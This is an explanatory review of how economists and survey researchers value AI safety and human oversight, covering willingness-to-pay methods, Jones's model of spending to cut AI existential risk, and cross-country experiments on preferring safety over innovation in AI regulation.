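# What people would pay or give up for AI safety and human oversight

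## How researchers put a price on human control of AI

Researchers measure what people would give up to make AI less dangerous or to keep a human in charge of it. This could be money, a more accurate diagnosis or faster innovation. The methods come mostly from environmental and health economics, where researchers have asked people since the 1960s to value things that have no market price, such as an unspoilt coast or a safer road.

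Human oversight means that a person authorises an AI system's actions, checks them, or can override the system or shut it down. These powers differ considerably in strength and cost, so a price estimated for one does not apply to the others. For example, having a radiologist read every scan alongside the software provides more oversight, and costs more, than having a manager who can switch the software off.

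### Agreeing, choosing and paying

Suppose a pollster asks a patient whether a doctor should check every diagnosis that an AI system makes. The patient can say yes without giving anything up, and can also agree that diagnoses should be cheap and arrive the same day, because the pollster never asks the patient to choose between these wishes. If the patient instead has to pick between two clinics that differ only in whether a doctor checks the AI, picking the one with the doctor shows that the check is worth something to the patient, though it could be as little as a cent. Researchers can begin to learn how much more the patient would pay, or how much longer they would wait, only when the clinic with the doctor charges more or has a longer queue.

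Most research on public opinion about AI measures, at most, whether people agree with something, not what they would give up for it. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and drew on a database of 189 public opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023. Of the questions in those surveys, 88% concern what people know or believe about AI and how they judge it, 4% concern emotions and 7% concern behaviour. Questions about a sacrifice have no category of their own, so a coder could file "would you pay $10 for this?" under behaviour or judgement. But none of the review's six themes is about what people would give up. Dreksler and colleagues find general support for careful management and regulation of AI, and they warn that people who support a use of AI do not necessarily intend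 to use it. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, could point to only a few earlier attempts to measure what consumers would pay for particular aspects of AI, and most of those relied on hypothetical answers.

Road safety has a longer record of such surveys, and one of them shows that people can approve of a safety measure without being willing to pay for it. In *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,667 Swedes about ways to protect cyclists and pedestrians. Some 80% rated better anti-slip treatment of winter paths as fairly good or very good. The researchers then asked a random part of the sample how much more tax they would pay for this treatment if it halved the risk of an accident. The median answer was 5 kronor a month, roughly half a US dollar, and 29% would pay nothing. If that part of the sample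 resembled the rest, at least about one respondent in eleven called the measure good but would pay nothing for it. Some of those people presumably objected to taxes in general, and the researchers reran their analysis without zero answers given for that reason.

### Paying to gain and being paid to lose

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up, in money or another good, to obtain something. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for losing something or going without it. Which one a researcher should measure depends on the reference point, the situation a person compares a change with to judge it a gain or a loss.

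If AI software already reads a hospital's scans alone and management offers to add a clinician for a fee, patients stand to gain a service, and WTP is the natural measure. If clinicians read the scans today and management wants to hand the work to software, patients stand to lose that same service, and the natural measure is the discount that would make up for the loss. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017), a widely used set of recommendations for valuation surveys, advises researchers to choose between the two measures by asking what respondents regard as already theirs. Patients who see a human decision as a right may find it odd to be asked to pay for one.

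Most studies measure willingness to pay (WTP) anyway. Questions about compensation are harder to frame so that people have a reason to answer truthfully, and more respondents reject the scenario. Johnston and colleagues accept this as a practical compromise, but point out that WTP can overstate or understate the value of a change that is really a loss, because what people would pay can differ from what they would accept as compensation.

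### Asking for an amount

Contingent valuation is a survey method that describes a hypothetical change and asks respondents what they would pay for it. According to a guide from the marine research project MARBEFES (2026), the researcher must first define the present and future conditions and decide whose values to measure. The scenario also needs a believable mechanism. Respondents can't price a change as vague as "AI will be safer," so the scenario might specify that a named agency will inspect certain systems before release, and that this will lower a stated risk by a stated amount.

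The survey then specifies the payment vehicle, which is how respondents would pay, such as through a tax, a fee or a higher insurance premium. It has to make clear who pays, how often and for how long, and whether anyone can opt out, because these details can change people's answers. A voluntary donation encourages people to free ride, or enjoy the benefit while others pay for it, and some people don't pay income tax. Some researchers therefore describe an unavoidable rise in the cost of living instead.

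The simplest method is to ask people how much they would pay, but such open questions attract many zeros and many unrealistically high sums. The Swedish researchers used a payment card, a list of amounts from nothing to more than 100 kronor a month from which respondents picked the most they would pay. For goods that a government would provide, Johnston and colleagues prefer a single yes/no question, such as whether respondents would vote for a programme that cost their household $40 a year. The cost shown varies randomly between respondents. If the vote could really decide the matter and payment is compulsory, respondents do best to answer truthfully, voting yes if the programme is worth at least the stated cost to them and no otherwise.

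Each answer places one person's WTP above or below one figure, and a statistical model has to do the rest. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (the initials stand for "single binary choice"), illustrate this with a textbook exercise about restoring wetlands. The costs run from $5 to $50, and the share of people who say yes falls from 91% to 2%. A logit model, which fits an S-shaped curve to such shares, gives

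probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.80 − 0.14 × cost)).

At a cost of $20, the expression in brackets equals zero and the probability is one half, so the typical respondent is indifferent. The $20 is the constant divided by the size of the cost coefficient (2.80 / 0.14).

Whitehead and colleagues reanalysed 120 data sets from 51 published articles. In 22% of the comparisons between cost amounts, the share of yes answers did not fall as the cost rose. Near the top of the cost range, an average of 23% of respondents still said yes, so researchers have to guess how much more they would have paid. With the formula above, 18% of the data sets produced a negative WTP, as if people would need compensation for receiving the good. A single figure from a yes/no survey is therefore hard to trust fully without seeing how people answered at the highest and lowest costs.

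### Inferring a price from choices

A discrete choice experiment measures the value of each feature of a good, whereas a contingent valuation survey measures the value of the good as a whole. People choose between options whose features vary, usually including cost, and researchers estimate the value of each feature from these choices. For example, a respondent might choose between a diagnostic service with a clinician's check, 90% accuracy and a $50 fee and one with no check, 94% accuracy and a $20 fee, then choose between several more such pairs.

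The arithmetic is short. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the choice model gives clinician oversight a coefficient of 0.6 and each dollar of cost a coefficient of −0.02. The coefficients are in units of "utility", an arbitrary scale of how attractive an option is. Oversight adds 0.6 to an option's score and every dollar takes away 0.02, so it takes 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 dollars to cancel the gain from oversight. In general:

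WTP for a feature = −(coefficient of the feature) / (coefficient of cost).

We can check the result by comparing two services that differ only in oversight and price. If the one with oversight costs $30 more, their scores are equal and the model predicts an even split. If it costs only $10 more, its score is higher by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the model predicts that about 60% of people will choose it.

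WTP can also be measured in accuracy, by dividing by the coefficient for accuracy instead of the one for cost. If each percentage point of accuracy has a coefficient of 0.15 (again an invented number), oversight is worth 0.6 / 0.15 = 4 percentage points. On these numbers, people would keep the clinician even if the service got up to four more diagnoses wrong in every hundred.

When tired respondents answer more erratically, all the coefficients shrink, but the price stays the same if they shrink in proportion, because it is a ratio of coefficients. Whether they do is uncertain. Johnston and colleagues cite some studies in which complicated choice tasks distorted the coefficients unevenly and others that found no effect on the estimated values. A very small cost coefficient also makes the price enormous and unstable, because calculating the price means dividing by a number near zero.

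The $30 is also an average, so it can hide never-switchers, respondents who reject the AI system at every improvement offered. The survey can show only that their price lies beyond the range it tested. The average could be $30 if everyone cares moderately about oversight, or if most people barely care and a minority will not do without it. A hospital deciding whether to drop its clinicians would want to know which is the case.

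### When the options carry no price

A conjoint experiment, common in political science, is a choice survey of the same kind that measures how each feature changes the chance that an option is chosen. It often includes no price. Suppose, for example, that respondents compare pairs of AI laws, and that requiring human approval raises a law's chance of selection by ten percentage points, while requiring labels on AI-generated images raises it by five. This would show that human approval makes a law more popular, and that it has a larger effect than labels among the laws compared.

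The ten points don't show how much people would give up for human approval. They would be the same whether people would pay a great deal for it or wouldn't pay even a dollar. And if respondents must pick one of two laws, with no option to keep things as they are, a law can win every comparison even if most people want neither. Johnston and colleagues raise a similar objection to surveys that ask people to rank options, because a ranking may not reveal whether anyone would pay for the change. Researchers can address these problems by including a drawback among the features, which need not be money. If some of the laws delay new medicines by a stated number of years, researchers can see whether people still choose human approval despite the delay, and can divide one coefficient by the other as before.

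### Reasons to doubt the answers

The economist Scott complained in 1965: "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." Economists now call this problem hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. In Lee's experiment, participants could keep $5 they had earned or give it to children with cancer. When the choice was hypothetical, 61.3% said they would give the money away; when it was real, 29.7% did. Warning participants about the bias before asking the question, which economists call cheap talk, lowered the hypothetical figure only to 47.9%. When the question was about compensation, people understated how much they would require. They said they would leave Facebook for a week for a median of $4.94, but asked for $15.61 when they would actually have to do it, although part of that difference seems to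 have come from the nuisance of being monitored.

*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 87 valuation studies, estimates that people overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of two in hypothetical surveys. Halving every survey figure to correct for this would be a mistake. In *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ*, Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025) ran hypothetical and real-money versions of the same choice experiment with over 2,100 German and French investors, and willingness to pay was not significantly higher in the hypothetical version. Johnston and colleagues note that much of the evidence for the bias comes from laboratory purchases of private goods, in surveys that gave people little reason to answer truthfully, and that comparisons with actual votes do not always show it.

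That objection depends on whether the survey is consequential, meaning that respondents see some chance that their answers will influence the decision and that they will have to pay if the change goes ahead. Researchers try to make surveys consequential by telling people that their answers may affect policy. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a meta-analysis of 131 studies, found that this technique helps to reduce the bias, as does cheap talk. Belief in the survey's influence does not always lower the figures, though. The Swedes who expected the road-safety survey to shape policy offered about 8 kronor a month more than those who did not. Perhaps they took the question more seriously, or perhaps people who badly want safer roads are also more likely to believe that the survey will influence policy.

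Researchers also use a scope test to check whether people value a larger risk reduction more than a smaller one. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues offered half of their sample a 10% cut in accident risk and the other half a 50% cut. Willingness to pay was almost the same in both groups. The researchers suspect that people were valuing the lights and gritted paths themselves, with little regard for the accidents they would prevent. Economists disagree about how much failing the test proves, and Johnston and colleagues accept that in some valid cases value does not rise with quantity. But if people would pay $20 for either a small cut in risk or one five times as large, researchers learn little about what the cut is worth to them.

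### Oversight for oneself and safety for everyone

The term "AI safety" covers two kinds of good that are easily confused. The first is oversight of a decision about oneself, which economists call a private good. A patient can in principle pay for a clinician to check an AI diagnosis, and the benefit goes to that patient and not to a neighbour who declines to pay. The second, a public good, is a lower risk for everyone, such as a smaller chance that some AI system causes a catastrophe. Nobody can buy that for one household. Because people benefit from the lower risk whether or not they pay, everyone has a reason to let others pay, so a government has to provide the good collectively, usually from taxes.

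The distinction between private and public goods does not exactly match the one between individual decisions and large risks. A person applying for a benefit may want a human to look at their file, but cannot buy that review because the state sets one rule for all applicants. The value people place on a private good also cannot be reused for a public one. The Swedish survey offered some measures in both forms. To halve the risk of slipping, people would pay an average of 18 kronor a month for their own studded shoes or tyres, and 12 for public treatment of the paths. For a phone app that warns approaching cars, they would pay more for the public version (11 kronor) than the private one (8 kronor). The researchers tentatively attributed this to greater trust in an app from the authorities. An AI safeguard is more like the unfamiliar app than the gritted path, so it cannot be assumed that people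 will pay more for protection they buy themselves.

Economists often convert what people would pay to reduce a risk of death into the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together are expected to prevent one death. In an invented example, 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million and could expect to prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. Any weakness in the survey carries over to this value. If the same people had offered the same $50 for a reduction five times as large, the value would have been $1 million.

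## What lower catastrophic risk from AI is worth

Economists can put a figure on a lower risk of AI catastrophe without surveying anyone, by borrowing the value of a statistical life from other hazards. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so at which US government agencies value each death that a safety rule prevents. Jones, an economist at Stanford, multiplies this by a 1% chance that AI kills everyone:

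$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 per person.

By this estimate, the average American would give up $100,000 to remove the risk, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The money would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, and people could spread the payments over the ten or twenty years before the risk arrives. Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could then be appropriate.

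He infers this value from other risks and did not ask anyone about AI. The $10 million is based on how people trade money against more familiar dangers, for example by taking higher wages for hazardous work. He assumes the 1%, which is cautious compared with the survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

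Jones also compares AI risk with Covid-19. In response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, Americans cut back their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. People actually bore this loss, so it is better evidence of a sacrifice than any calculated figure. But the disease was already killing people around them, and Jones concedes there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

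### A model of optimal spending

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on what the spending achieves, so Jones builds a model in which an average person divides income between consumption and protection. Part of the risk is unavoidable, and spending wears down the rest with diminishing returns:

remaining risk = unavoidable risk + removable risk × (1 − ξ)^n

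Here n is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and ξ is 0.5. Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

In this calculation, any catastrophe would happen after ten years. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and people discount the future by 1% a year. They are also assumed to be selfish, so future generations count for nothing. An extra dollar of consumption is worth more to people when they consume less, and four times as much if their consumption halves. Under these assumptions, the average person should keep spending on protection until another dollar would do as much good spent on consumption instead.

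With these numbers, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
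| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective protection can lower the optimal budget, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the risk reduction. Ineffective protection also lowers it, because spending on it reduces risk so little.

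Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These results depend on the ranges he chose, so the 65.1% is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP is a good idea.

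In 33.1% of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing. Jones derives an approximate rule for these cases. Spending nothing is optimal if

ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where T is the number of years before the risk arrives and WTP is the value of eliminating the removable risk, in years of GDP. He puts the WTP at 0.6, so the baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. If protection were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the person should keep the money. The same is true if the initial risk is only 0.1%.

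### A problem with the baseline

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the model's assumption that a life is worth $10 million. If half of a 1% risk is removable, eliminating that half is worth 0.5% of $10 million, or $50,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of the removable half, which comes to about $40 million for each death avoided. Using consumption per person ($56,000) instead of GDP lowers that to about $27 million, still far more than the assumed $10 million.

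All these results come from the March 2025 version of the paper, and the likely cause is a mismatch of units in it. Jones measures spending against ten years of output but the value of a life against one year of consumption, so a life counts for ten times as much as it should. The same factor of ten appears as T in his rule for spending nothing. Without that factor, the baseline product is 0.3 and the average person should spend nothing.

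A smaller budget, such as 1% of GDP, could still be worthwhile. It would cost about $850 per person a year, or $8,500 over ten years. At $10 million a life, that is worth spending if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.915%. If the risk is 5%, the money has to eliminate less than a fiftieth of it. It is unclear whether $8,500 per person would buy that much safety, and Jones assumes an answer through ξ rather than estimating one.

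In the abstract of his chapter in a 2025 volume on the economics of transformative AI, Jones repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered. Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he works, put this at more than $310 billion a year and also mentioned scenarios above 20% of GDP, a figure much harder to defend than 1%.

### From one person's risk to everyone's

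The value of a statistical life comes from choices about very small risks, such as a one in 10,000 chance of dying at work. Multiplying it by 1% assumes that people would pay at the same rate to avoid a risk a hundred times larger. That assumption fails once the risk is large enough, because people have limited money. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a median estimate among US respondents of a 15% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. At $10 million a life, removing that risk would be worth $1.5 million per person, or almost 18 years of GDP per person, which few people could pay.

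The reply is that a proper model, such as Jones's, does not multiply in this way. In his model, each further dollar of consumption that people give up hurts more than the last, which limits spending. His full calculation puts baseline spending at 15.8% of GDP, while a rougher version that leaves out this effect gives 40%. Growiec and Prettner take a similar approach in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and express willingness to pay as a share of consumption, so it can never exceed what people have. They calculate that a benevolent planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. The share is so high partly because the future at stake is endless and very prosperous.

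These models deal with the limits of people's budgets, but they still have to start from a reliable price for small risks. The Swedish road-safety survey casts doubt on whether surveys can supply one, because Andersson Järnberg and colleagues found that the size of the risk reduction barely affected what people offered. Beattie, Covey and colleagues gave respondents the chance to discuss safety issues and key concepts, but still subtitled their paper, *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*, "caveat investigator" (let the investigator beware).

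Another objection is that the death of everyone differs in kind from the death of one person. Whether this affects the price depends on what people care about, as Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show with a simple model. Each year a person faces a risk m of dying alone and a risk M of dying with everybody else. The chance of surviving the year is

(1 − m) × (1 − M).

Suppose the yearly risk of private death, m, is 2% and the yearly risk of extinction, M, is zero, and then suppose the two values are swapped. A person's chance of surviving the year is 98% either way, so a purely selfish person has no reason to pay more to avoid extinction than to avoid a private death of the same probability. The two cases differ for someone who cares about their whole family line, in which births replace deaths. Private deaths don't end the line, so its future is secure in the first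 case. In the second case, the line has a 2% chance of ending every year, and having more children offers no protection.

For selfish people, then, a personal value does carry over to extinction, apart from the problem of size. Jones sets out an uncomfortable consequence of this in slides from November 2025. He asks how large a one-time risk of killing everyone people would accept from AI if it raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer is 33% if extra income loses its value slowly as people get richer, and 2% or less if it loses its value faster. But if AI also halved mortality by curing diseases such as cancer, people would accept a risk of about 25% even in the second case, because only their total risk of dying matters to them, whether the cause is cancer or AI. Anyone who uses the value of a statistical life to argue for more spending on AI safety has to accept this result too.

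People who care about their descendants, or about humanity's future, would pay more than the selfish figure. Jones therefore treats his baseline as conservative, and optimal spending in his model nearly doubles when future people count even modestly. People also have reason to pay more to prevent extinction than to prevent only their own death, because their children can inherit whatever they don't spend on their own safety, but nobody would be left to inherit it after an extinction.

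Growiec and Prettner point to an effect in the opposite direction. The more seriously people take the threat that humanity may not survive, the less weight they give to the future, and the less reason they have to invest in protecting it. This effect has to be weighed against the direct gain from prevention, which grows with the risk. Jones can include other threats to humanity by discounting the future more heavily, and he expects this to make little difference as long as those threats are small.

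The personal value is a floor only in that it leaves out everything people care about beyond their own survival. It could be too high if the amount people would pay to avoid each unit of risk falls sharply for large risks, and we can't use a model to settle that without evidence of what people would give up.

### Surveys that ask for money

Eleven searches in several wordings, six of the web and five of a preprint server, found no direct valuation of lower catastrophic risk from AI, meaning a study that asks people whether they would pay a stated tax for a programme that lowers the risk by a stated amount. They also found no study that asked people to pay, through taxes, prices or forgone income, to keep AI under human control in society as a whole. The searches did not cover news archives or PubMed, the main database of medical research, so they may have missed such a study. They found no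 median or mean payment for lower AI risk, no count of the people who would pay nothing, and no scope test, which checks whether people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk.

The closest design, registered in May 2026, is in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026). It compares autonomous AI with AI under human oversight, and measures how much better the system would have to perform, how much more equally it would have to treat people, or how much money it would have to save before participants support handing a task over to it. This is closer to willingness to accept (WTA) than to willingness to pay, since participants state what would make up for handing the task to a machine. The design also includes a donation task with real money. However, it is about delegating tasks and would not give a price for a lower chance of catastrophe.

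In other experiments, people choose between AI safety and something else they want, such as faster innovation, and polls measure support for safety rules, but neither method shows how much money people would pay for safety.

Anyone who runs the missing survey will have to decide how much to tell people about the risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, which raises awareness of such dangers, asked Americans and Dutch people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. According to Rethink Priorities, about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. Yet when asked for a number, the median American puts the chance of extinction from AI at 15%. Many people evidently have no settled view of the risk until someone brings it up, so a valuation survey might create some of the concern it measures. Researchers would also have to persuade people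 who put the risk at 15% to accept a stated risk of 1%. Otherwise, those people would be valuing a different programme from the one in the question.

### How people rank the prevention of extinction

Without prices, the best evidence is how people judge extinction and rank its prevention against other goals. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but they did not consider extinction uniquely bad. They saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction, in which most people die but the survivors rebuild, than between near-extinction and extinction. More of them considered extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences or told them that the future would otherwise be extremely good.

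This matters for the floor in Jones's model. If people mostly think of the immediate deaths, as Schubert and colleagues conclude, then a value built up from individual lives may be close to their own view, and concern for future generations might add less to their willingness to pay than philosophers would expect. But these are moral judgements, and nobody had to give anything up to make them.

Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin asked how preventing extinction compares with other problems facing society. People gave it priority but did not place it above all other issues, and arguments for ranking it higher did little to change their minds. So the public does not appear to think that a risk to all of humanity automatically outweighs everything else. This kind of ranking does not measure how much money people would move from one problem to another.

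*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) comes closer to a question about money, because participants had a hypothetical $100 million to divide between projects against three unnamed disasters. They played the director of an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. For each disaster, they saw how likely it was and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. They were asked to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. In all, 2,072 Americans completed the experiments and passed a check that they were following the task.

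How the money is divided matters even when it would raise the chance of surviving each disaster by the same amount, because humanity has to survive every disaster and so the chances multiply. In an invented example with two disasters, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving the first and a 70% chance of surviving the second, and the full budget would raise either chance by 20 percentage points. Spending it all on the first gives an overall chance of 30% × 70% = 21%, spending it all on the second gives 10% × 90% = 9%, and splitting it evenly gives 20% × 80% = 16%.

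Elga and colleagues prove a general rule that money should go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio, which is the chance of surviving the disaster divided by how much the full budget would raise that chance. A danger therefore deserves more money when spending does more to reduce it, and also when humanity is less likely to survive it.

Participants followed the first half of this rule much better than the second. They gave more to the disasters that money could do most about, but too little to the ones that humanity was least likely to survive. They also spread the money too evenly. On a measure where an equal three-way split scores about 1.10, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and participants' averaged 1.03. Some of that evenness may come from averaging, since if people each put everything into a different project, the group's average would still look even.

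The original participants had seen how much the money would reduce the chance of each disaster. The researchers then showed a new group how much it would increase the chance of avoiding each one. Another group also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply the chance of survival, which left them little arithmetic to do. Neither version significantly changed the allocations. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed the check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

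These results don't measure willingness to pay, because the $100 million was imaginary and participants could not keep any of it or spend it on schools. The disasters were also unnamed, so the results don't show how people feel about AI in particular. They do suggest that if AI were the danger humanity was least likely to survive, people dividing a fixed safety budget would tend to give it too little, even if they cared only about survival. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the overall risk of extinction. A valuation survey could likewise state how much the AI programme would reduce the total risk, so that respondents don't have to combine the probabilities themselves.

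## Safety against innovation in a seven-country experiment

In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists in Gothenburg and Stockholm, used a conjoint experiment to study whether people want government rules for AI to put safety or innovation first. The experiment surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and did not include a price.

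Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The two proposals always differed in at least one of these features:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules should strengthen | "people's safety against AI harms" | "technological innovation in AI" |
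| Who develops them | "government authorities" | "technology firms" |
| Where they apply | "national level" | "international level" |

Before each set of three pairs, respondents read a few lines about the possible benefits and harms of AI in that area. The workplace text listed productivity and economic growth as benefits and lost jobs as a harm. For policing, the concerns were bias, over-policing and privacy, and for warfare they included arms races and human responsibility. None of the texts mentions human extinction, so respondents who voted for safety may only have wanted to avoid losing their jobs to AI. The results therefore don't apply to the catastrophic risks in Jones's model.

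### What each feature added

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Respondents | Safety, not innovation | Government, not firms | International, not national | Safety's share when the aims differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | 69% |
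| Germany | 2,010 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 | 68% |
| United States | 2,012 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* | 65% |
| South Africa | 2,026 | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 | 62% |
| Brazil | 2,066 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 | 58% |
| India | 2,060 | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 | 53% |
| China | 2,036 | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 | 51% |
| All | 14,239 | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | 61% |

The British figure of 22.2 is a difference in percentage points, not the share of British people who favour safety. According to the statistical model, British respondents chose a proposal for national rules, written by the government, 39.8% of the time when it aimed to promote innovation and 62.0% of the time when it aimed at safety.

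It also understates how often safety won a direct contest. In three out of seven pairs, on average, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not influence the choice. The last column of the table corrects for this with a short calculation that Lundgren and Tallberg do not report:

safety's share = 50% + effect / (2 × 4/7).

When one proposal offered safety and the other innovation, British respondents chose safety about 69% of the time, while Chinese respondents chose each about equally often.

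Overall, the aim of the rules mattered about four times as much as who wrote them or where they applied. The aim had a similar effect in all three areas, adding 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. The exceptions were China, where respondents cared far more about having the government in charge than about the aim, and India, where international rules had the largest effect.

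The preference for safety looks much milder in the ratings. National rules written by a government to promote innovation scored an average of 4.53 out of 7, and the same rules with safety as their aim scored 4.75. Both scores lie between "neither support nor oppose" and "somewhat support". People on average mildly supported both kinds of proposal, and having to pick one turned the small difference between them into a clear majority for safety.

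### Who puts safety first

Support for regulating AI did not always come with a strong preference for safety over innovation. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, Chinese respondents agreed most strongly, averaging 5.59 out of 7, just ahead of the British at 5.54. But the British favoured safety over innovation by a wide margin, while the Chinese favoured it only slightly. Some of the Chinese agreement may reflect a habit of giving high ratings, since Chinese respondents also rated every proposal more highly than people elsewhere did.

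Careless answers could explain part of the weak result in India. One survey question told people to tick only "radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, and 53% of Indian respondents failed to do so. People who don't read the proposals choose almost at random, which pulls every effect towards zero. Optimism about AI is a more likely explanation than carelessness in China, where 69% passed the check, compared with 61% across all countries. Chinese respondents were the most inclined in the seven countries to see AI as an opportunity, and Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more positive about AI.

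Still, a country's level of worry about AI is a poor predictor of how highly its people rank safety. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, Americans were the most concerned about AI and Brazilians the fourth most concerned (The National, 2025). But in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the safety effect in Brazil is less than half as large as in Britain.

Worry predicts the choice better when individuals are compared. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity favoured safety more strongly than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. So did people who found AI's consequences unpredictable, and people who expected AI to affect them badly at work, through policing or in war. Lundgren and Tallberg registered all three predictions before running the survey.

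These correlations don't show that fear of AI makes people put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly chose which proposals promised safety, so they can say that the promise itself won votes, but they had no control over who was afraid. Distrust of technology companies could lead someone both to expect harm from AI and to want strict rules, and people who trusted these companies less did tend to see more risk in AI (a correlation of −0.37). People who already want strict rules may also be quicker to call AI dangerous. The survey asked about general risk before showing any proposals, which rules out only that respondents' choices shaped those answers. To find out whether fear matters, researchers would have to change it at random, for example by telling a random half of the respondents about accidents involving AI.

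### Algorithms that create or destroy jobs

An earlier experiment came closer to putting an economic cost on restricting AI. In 2019, *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) asked 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China to compare pairs of algorithms and choose which one should be prohibited. Some of the algorithms created new jobs, and some put people like the respondent at risk of unemployment. Banning an algorithm that created jobs meant giving up those jobs, although the experiment presented the effects on jobs as consequences of the AI systems, not of the bans.

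The next table shows how many percentage points each property added to the chance that people would ban an algorithm. Asterisks again mark effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | High risk of unemployment | New jobs | Data taken without consent | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
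| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3* | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9* | +4* |
| India | +7 (somewhat high risk) | −7* | +8 | +2* |

In every country, people were more willing to ban an algorithm that threatened their jobs and less willing to ban one that created jobs. In Britain, creating jobs lowered the chance of a ban by 14 points, which offset the 14-point increase from taking data without consent. In Germany, creating jobs offset only a little over half of the effect of taking data without consent.

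Ehret used the results to predict what people would do about an algorithm that takes data without consent, discriminates, weighs people against money and makes decisions nobody can understand. Even if it created jobs and threatened none, people in no country were clearly less likely to ban it than the average algorithm, and people in Germany were more likely to. People were no more likely than average to ban an algorithm with none of these faults, even if it put jobs at risk and created none.

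Chinese and German respondents reacted the same way to new jobs and differed mainly over privacy and discrimination. Ehret takes this as some support for the theory that people in richer countries give more weight to non-material values. Lundgren and Tallberg's results partly fit the theory, because safety had its largest effects in the three richest countries. But the safety effect was 14.2 points in South Africa and 1.3 in China, which are both upper-middle-income countries.

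Ehret's samples were small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and the Indian sample was mostly educated men from cities. Ehret also never told participants how many jobs an algorithm would create. The results therefore show that job creation affects what people would ban, but not how many jobs they would give up for, say, an algorithm that asks for consent.

### Are governments out of step with their citizens?

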